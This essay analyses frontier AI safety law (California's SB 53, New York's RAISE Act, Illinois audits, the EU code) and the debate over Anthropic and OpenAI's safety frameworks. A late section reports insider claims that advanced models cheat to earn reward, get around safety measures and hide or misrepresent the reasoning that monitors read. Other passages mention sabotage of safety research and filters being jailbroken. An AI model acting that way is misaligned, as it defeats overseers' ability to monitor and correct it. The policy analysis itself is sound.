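SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". Nobody has to approve the justification, and the new version does not have to be as strict as the old one. A company that dropped a pause commitment could comply by publishing the new version and explaining the change.

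A developer could not drop a whole subject, because its framework must still cover all ten. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a change to its framework but does not specify which version binds it until then. Suppose a company weakens a safeguard on 1 March, releases a model that meets only the weaker rule on 10 March, and publishes the change on 30 March. The company could argue that the new framework already applied at the release. The attorney general could answer that the old one still applied because it was the version the public could read.

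Even so, the duty to justify changes improves on the voluntary system because it makes a decline in standards easier to notice, though it does not prevent one. Zhu found that developers often left material changes out of their announcements, and a large developer that did this now would risk a penalty.

There are good arguments for stopping there. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A rule against ever weakening a framework could also lead companies to promise less in the first place. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own practices and disclose the evidence,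 while public bodies gain the power to check it. The report says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

### New York removes a fixed requirement

New York first chose a stricter rule, which a company could not have escaped by editing its own policy. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by crimes a model commits largely on its own.

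New York later replaced that text with one modelled on California's. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes how a framework replaced the earlier "safety and security protocol", which had to specify protections that would reduce the risk of critical harm. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer bans unreasonably risky releases. It penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, and has the same 30-day rule for changes as California's law.

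| | New York, original | New York, amended | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duties begin | 90 days after enactment | January 2027 | January 2026 | January 2028 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
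| Highest penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million | $3 million |

The amended law goes slightly further than California's by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could use these powers to make frameworks more informative, but the law does not expressly let it set a minimum level of safeguards.

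A court applying the original ban would have had to decide which risks are unreasonable, and might well have looked at what other developers do. But under American negligence law, common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although such radios were not yet in general use. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt available precautions, and that courts must in the end decide what is required. A ban on unreasonable risk could have given judges the same role for AI.

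Fixed requirements can also be weak. Under SB 53 and the amended New York law, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's original text also covered theft that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so companies would have had to report some thefts before anyone was hurt.

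### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

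California and New York only require a company to describe how it uses outside assessors. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls this a self-described policy commitment. California's enacted law, SB 53, does not require annual audits, but according to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required them from 2030, a date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

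An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The audit can therefore expose a company that doesn't do what it promised. The auditor must also report material deviations from the rule on publishing and justifying framework changes, so unannounced changes like those Zhu found would be harder to hide.

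The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. If a developer promises monthly security tests and carries out ten in a year, the auditor should report the two missing tests. If the developer then changes the promise to one test a year and explains why, ten tests are more than enough, so the audit result improves although the company's practice is the same.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

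Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated it. In February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that this rating required special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

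OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. In the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had written that the safeguards were necessary only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxy tests.

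The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the complaint has no publicly known outcome. If OpenAI's explanation changed what the framework required, it could count as a material modification that needed a published justification. If it only clarified the original meaning, OpenAI broke no promise. SB 53 excuses false or misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover breaches of a framework.

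Almost the whole dispute was about what OpenAI's text meant. If the law had set a fixed requirement, the parties would have argued about whether a model with these abilities was safe to release without the extra safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The law lets a company choose its own plan and change it, as long as the company follows the current version and is honest about it.

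California has since sued OpenAI over other events. The state's Attorney General opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit, filed on 15 November, alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect people adequately (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

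That accusation measures OpenAI against what public safety requires, which is an absolute standard. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer that follows its own framework can still be liable under those laws. These are still allegations, and OpenAI can contest them.

### Separate documents for the law and for voluntary promises

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about the Preparedness Framework. Three months later, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) writes that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

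Anthropic had made the same division in December 2025. It wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar rules, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary safety policy. The framework's numerical measures of large-scale harm match those in SB 53.

The penalty for breaking a framework applies to the developer's "own frontier AI framework". The companies classify the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and if a court accepts this, breaking a promise that appears only in those documents would not in itself trigger the penalty. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. By its own classification, it had no duty under SB 53 to justify the change, though it did so anyway.

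A court might not accept OpenAI's labels for its two documents. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers of the legal document to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployment.

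The ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could therefore also be penalized for claiming to follow a voluntary promise while ignoring it, but not for openly withdrawing the promise.

A complaint like the Midas Project's would probably be harder to win under the newer document. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" adapted to a model's abilities, but doesn't tie a specific misalignment safeguard to a High cyber rating. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control risk tiers exploratory. It does promise to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, as the law requires, and to assess the whole framework at least once every 12 months.

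The companies have a legitimate reason to keep the documents separate. If every ambitious promise became enforceable, the company that promised most would face the greatest legal risk, and a less careful rival could avoid that risk by promising little. A voluntary policy lets a company try stricter rules before it knows whether it can keep them. But readers may assume that the better-known document is the binding one. A scorecard that combines the two, as the AI Safety Index did for Anthropic, can give credit for both legal duties and voluntary aims without distinguishing between them.

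### Who decides what is acceptable under the EU code

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

Under Measure 4.1, the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk. For each major danger, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. It must explain how it will use these tiers and justify why they keep the risk acceptable. Measure 4.2 allows it to go ahead only if it has found the risk acceptable. The developer therefore has a fixed duty to reach an acceptable level of risk, but it proposes that level itself.

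In its Frontier Governance Framework, for example, OpenAI sets three tiers of cyberattack capability, from giving help equivalent to public resources to finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It compares test results with the tiers, adds a safety margin, and records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. It does not state what probability of harm would be too high.

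Unlike SB 53, the EU system has a regulator that can dispute this reasoning. The European Commission's AI Office can request information, evaluate a model and demand changes. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could, from August 2026, fine developers of such models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are so new that there is little evidence of how strict an "acceptable" level the AI Office will require.

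The code also lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the developer may not need independent outside evaluators. According to OpenAI's framework, the company decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and it can skip the update for a model that meets this test.

A rival with weak safety standards would usually be a poor choice of reference. The reference model must have been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know enough about the model, which is easiest with its own models, and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. Accepting older models without the full assessment is a weaker safeguard, because an early release is little evidence that a model is safe.

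The commitment on security allows a looser comparison. It exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But it makes the requirement depend on the least protected models in the world. Suppose a closed model has a capability score of 70 and the best downloadable one has 65. The developer must protect its model. If another company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, the duty disappears, although the closed model is as dangerous as before. An overall score could also hide the closed model's lead in a particular ability, such as helping with a weapon.

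### At least as good as existing railways

A safety rule can compare a system with others without letting standards fall. Under a European railway engineering principle called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), a new rail system must offer an overall level of risk at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system. The railway standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB as one way to decide whether a risk is tolerable.

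Suppose, using invented figures, that three equivalent railways have 4, 6 and 9 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. If "any" includes the best of them, a new railway may have no more than 4. The table compares this limit with a rule that lets an operator lower its safety to just above that of its most careless competitor.

| Event | Limit under GAMAB | Limit set by the most careless competitor |
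|---|---|---|
| Three railways, at 4, 6 and 9 | 4 | Just under 9 |
| A new railway opens at 3 | 3 | Just under 9 |
| A careless operator runs trains at 20 | 3 | Just under 20 |

Under GAMAB, a safer newcomer tightens the limit for everyone else, while a dangerous one fails the test and leaves the limit unchanged. Under the other rule, the worst operator sets the limit. Competitor clauses like OpenAI's have further conditions, but they also use a less protective company as the point of comparison.

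GAMAB has weaknesses of its own. Because it concerns overall risk, a new railway may be worse in one respect, such as fire, if it makes up for this in another. It doesn't require improvement, so if every existing railway were dangerous, a new one could be just as dangerous. If traffic doubles and the death rate stays the same, twice as many people die.

The EU code's reference model, like the existing system in GAMAB, should already have been found acceptable. But GAMAB is a condition for approval, whereas the EU provision only reduces a developer's work. Under the code, a model that is less safe than its predecessor can still go on the market after a full assessment if it meets the developer's criteria.

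The principle would be hard to apply to AI. Railways have long accident records and many comparable systems, but a model with a new dangerous ability has no equivalent, and nobody has years of data on how often such models cause disasters. Regulators would also have to compare the risk that remains after safeguards, not just the safeguards themselves. Otherwise, a developer could meet the standard by keeping last year's protections on a much more capable model.

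## The dispute over supporting the most cautious developer

Because the laws largely let companies decide how safe a model has to be, much still depends on the people a developer needs, such as its staff, customers and investors. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk had supported Anthropic because they considered it the most careful developer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated that almost half of all AI safety talent worked at Anthropic, in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the rewritten policy. Anthropic still ranked first when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and people then argued about whether ranking first was a good enough reason to support it.

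### Choosing among the developers that exist

If the most careful developer stops developing AI, its staff and customers may move to a less careful one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change on these grounds. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that the company would probably lose its relevance if others went ahead. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

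In a more detailed version of the argument, Karnofsky says that some companies close behind the frontier don't want restraint at all and would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the idea that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which every party would prefer mutual restraint but each gains by breaking it. He argues that a company that paused would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a developer that wants rules for everyone may be more persuasive while it is ahead.

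He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause. He says he has a private document on the circumstances that would call for one, but doubts that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 was a small test of these predictions, and it did not make the company look deluded to everyone. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by then AI models had broken into real computer systems, so the public had more reason to take a warning seriously than in February. The pause was also short and covered only part of OpenAI's work, so it is weak evidence of what a long halt would do.

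Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows how quickly a customer can replace a cautious supplier. After Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models, the department stopped using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal hours later to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

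This supports the argument about customers better than the argument about pausing. OpenAI already had a model to sell. If the developer with the most capable model stopped training, its rivals would first have to catch up, and the frontier could advance more slowly in the meantime.

### Evidence for a race to the top

Supporters also hope that a careful leader will make other developers more careful. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which companies have incentives to strengthen their safeguards. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies introduced filters like its own against biological weapons. California, New York and the EU later began to require such frameworks.

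The order of events fits this account, but Anthropic was not the only influence. Karnofsky writes that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and pitch it to companies, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have adopted frameworks even if Anthropic had not gone first. Anthropic's example probably made adoption easier by showing that a company could publish such a policy and still compete.

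Weaker rules spread in a similar order. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors' conduct in October 2024, Google DeepMind added a competitor clause in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. If timing is evidence that Anthropic raised its rivals' standards, it is also evidence that Anthropic lowered them. METR may be a common source here too, because its original proposal recommended an escape clause. But METR's clause was strict, requiring a company first to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger and then to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

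A leader can also influence rivals through their employees. During the dispute with the Defense Department, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Google signers were a tiny share of the nearly 200,000 employees at its parent company, and OpenAI made its own deal soon afterwards. The letter shows that Anthropic's stand appealed to some of its rivals' staff, but not that it changed what those companies did.

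Karnofsky has himself become more doubtful that companies will compete on the wording of their policies. He now expects committed employees at some companies to do good work, and outsiders to press other companies to match the work that outsiders can see. He wants people to compare the companies' actual Risk Reports and Roadmaps. This comparison is useful because a good report from one company shows that another could have written one, but it depends on outsiders noticing when the best report gets worse.

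### A promise the company can keep

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy had begun to harm Anthropic's safety work. He thinks a promise works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as he runs faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record. His main example of success is Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. Building them required many departments to cooperate, including people with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have reached the same level without a public goal.

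The next goals were out of reach. The old policy implied that Anthropic would protect its most capable models against theft by states. Karnofsky thought it could do this in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its business so much that the effect would be similar. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

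A commenter called aysja drew the opposite conclusion from the same admission. If the prospect of an expensive pause tempts a company to understate danger, aysja argued, that is a reason to doubt that it can govern itself. Anthropic had responded by removing that consequence, which also left it free to release unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that people in every organisation feel pressure to avoid awkward conclusions, and that this does not show a failure of governance. He also denied that a stricter commitment is always less reckless.

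Both have a point. Lighter consequences may have made it easier for Anthropic to declare its research threshold met in November, but an honest report does not reduce the risk it describes unless someone acts on it. Karnofsky accepts that voluntary policies cannot keep risks low and writes that "we can't leave this up to the companies". One reader complained that this sentence was too deep in a long post and deserved far more prominence.

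### People who relied on the old promise

Karnofsky wants people to judge a revised policy on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. His critics reply that a promise also matters because other people plan around it. Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Some had also assured him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He had never thought that level of security was achievable.

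The best-documented example is an exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. A critic complained that the first policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions under which it "commits to pausing" were "very clear". After the policy changed, he said he had only been describing what the text required, not promising that it would stay the same. Habryka compared this to a website that assures users it will never share their private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

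Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought the Hubinger exchange was a poor example but conceded much of the wider complaint. In a reply that Mowshowitz quoted, he wrote that the early text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism. He also agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more.

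That earlier talk explains some of the anger. Ruben Bloom recalled that in 2022 Anthropic employees had told him the company would not push the frontier, which he took as a reason to worry less. When Anthropic later did push it, the company's defenders pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said he had never trusted the policy. As far as he could recall, AI companies had backed out of nearly every expensive safety promise when they had to keep it. The one exception he recalled was Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who had turned down higher offers for the company so that it could join Google with an ethics board, although in Yudkowsky's view Google then broke its promises about the board.

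Karnofsky asked for more specifics about who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of it. Thomas's admission, which goes against his own interest, is good evidence that staff gave the impression of a firm promise. There is much less evidence about how many people took a job, invested money or opposed stricter regulation because they believed it.

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise just because it had made one. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, given its goals, but said the company should still be accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He praised Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the rule, and suggested it now say it is "intending" to do things instead of "committed" to them.

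However, judging companies only by their own promises is risky, because companies will learn to promise less if breaking a promise hurts them more than never making one. In a comment on Mowshowitz's review, a reader who had lost trust in Anthropic still objected that people were punishing it more harshly than OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety as seriously.

### The best available and the good enough

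Mowshowitz's main objection to judging Anthropic by its rivals is that "reality does not grade on a curve". A dangerous model doesn't become safer because another company's is worse. The jailbreak defences that Karnofsky counts as a success, for example, may be among the strongest in the industry. But Habryka thought attackers could still get past any model's defences on a particular question with about ten hours of work, a small part of the effort needed to build a biological weapon. Others disputed his example, which concerned a chemical weapon outside the filters' intended scope. One tester reported that getting past the biological filters had taken closer to 40 hours, and that Anthropic had then fixed the weakness. Whether the defences are adequate depends on how much effort a serious attacker would make, and comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't show that.

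Calling a developer "cautious" can hide the same problem. Another commenter pointed out that caution describes what a company does, not a permanent part of its character. If a careful company starts moving as fast as a careless rival to keep up, people should stop calling it careful. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, METR's director, Chris Painter, liked the new policy's transparency but worried about a slow version of this, a "frog-boiling" effect. He feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

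By August 2026 it was no longer clear which company was the most cautious. OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, which Axios described as something of a role reversal. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, while Anthropic updated its models partly in response to complaints that they refused too much, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). ZURB reports that Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published plans for containing an escaped model, ranking OpenAI first with 3 out of 5 and Anthropic and Meta last.

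None of this proves that OpenAI had become safer overall, since it might have paused because its models were behaving worse. But someone who wanted to support the most careful developer would have had to compare the companies again in August, instead of supporting Anthropic regardless of how they compared.

For critics who oppose frontier development as such, it hardly matters which developer is most cautious. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". If every developer is taking an unacceptable risk with other people's lives, the least reckless one still needs to stop. This conclusion depends on how large the risk is and whether one company's stopping would reduce it, and Karnofsky and Habryka disagree about both.

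Some critics asked for less. I.M.J. McInnis wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable, instead of treating the lack of political will as beyond his control. Anthropic moved some way towards this in July. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). An early copy of the list, posted by akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 (47 percent) worked at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, welcomed the statement and noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it.

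The statement supports the view that people inside a leading company can use their position to press for common rules. But it calls for the ability to slow everyone down, and does not commit any of the companies to slowing down alone.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

A ranking of developers cannot show whether any of them can safely release its strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that in November 2026 many employees at the two leading companies no longer believed their own company could. Her account draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests and that researchers had no technical solution. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training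 new models.

According to the sources, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide or misrepresent the reasoning they write out before acting, which researchers read to monitor them.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to a proposal to keep the strongest models for internal use by saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

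These doubts are about whether the companies' safety measures are adequate. If neither company can control its strongest model, neither can decide whether to release it by knowing which of them is more careful. Mills's sources are anonymous, and she does not say what share of the staff agrees with them. But their doubts are more credible because they know the models better than outside graders do and many of them have a financial interest in releasing the models.

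Comparisons with rivals may still influence what the companies do next. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks as saying that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Every company can have that fear at once, in which case none of them stops building.

### Two rules for supporters

Suppose a group of engineers and investors supports one developer each year. The scores below are invented. Higher scores mean safer, and the group considers 60 the minimum acceptable score.

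| Year | A | B | C | Back the highest scorer | Back the highest scorer only at 60 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 55 | 35 | A | A |
| 2 | 65 | 50 | 30 | A | A |
| 3 | 55 | 45 | 25 | A | Nobody |
| 4 | 45 | 40 | 20 | A | Nobody |

Under the first rule, A keeps all of the group's support even after losing 30 points, so the group gives it no reason to stop at 60. Under the second rule, A has a reason to stay at 60, but if it falls below 60 anyway, the group may help B by withdrawing its support from A.

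Take the decision in year 3. Assume that the group's support determines which company leads, and that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 4 percent if A leads at its current level, 5 percent if B leads, and 3 percent if A leads after returning to 60. Let p be the chance that the threat of losing support makes A return to 60. If the group follows the second rule, the expected risk in percent is

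3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p.

This is lower than the 4 percent under the first rule only if p is greater than one half. With an 80 percent chance that A responds, the second rule gives a risk of 3.4 percent. With a 20 percent chance, it gives 4.6 percent, so the group would have done better to stay.

The result changes if A would stay in the lead without the group. The risk under the second rule is then 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p, so any chance of influencing A makes the threat worthwhile. This assumes that leaving does not make A more dangerous, which it could if the people who leave are A's best safety researchers.

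The second rule has other faults. It treats a score of 59 like a score of 20, so a developer that has already lost support gains nothing by improving from 45 to 55. It also gives A no reason to go beyond 60, even if more capable models later require 80. And once every developer is below the minimum, it offers no guidance to an engineer who will work for one of them anyway.

Supporters can avoid some of these faults by reducing their support in steps as the score falls, and by saying publicly when even the best developer is below the minimum. A would then lose some support with each decline and could regain it by raising its score. Supporters could still prefer A to B without calling A safe.

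Whether such pressure works on real companies is uncertain. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused in August, which suggests the risk of losing staff can matter to a developer. But OpenAI also had its models' behaviour to worry about, and Anthropic did not restore its pause commitment after being criticised in February.
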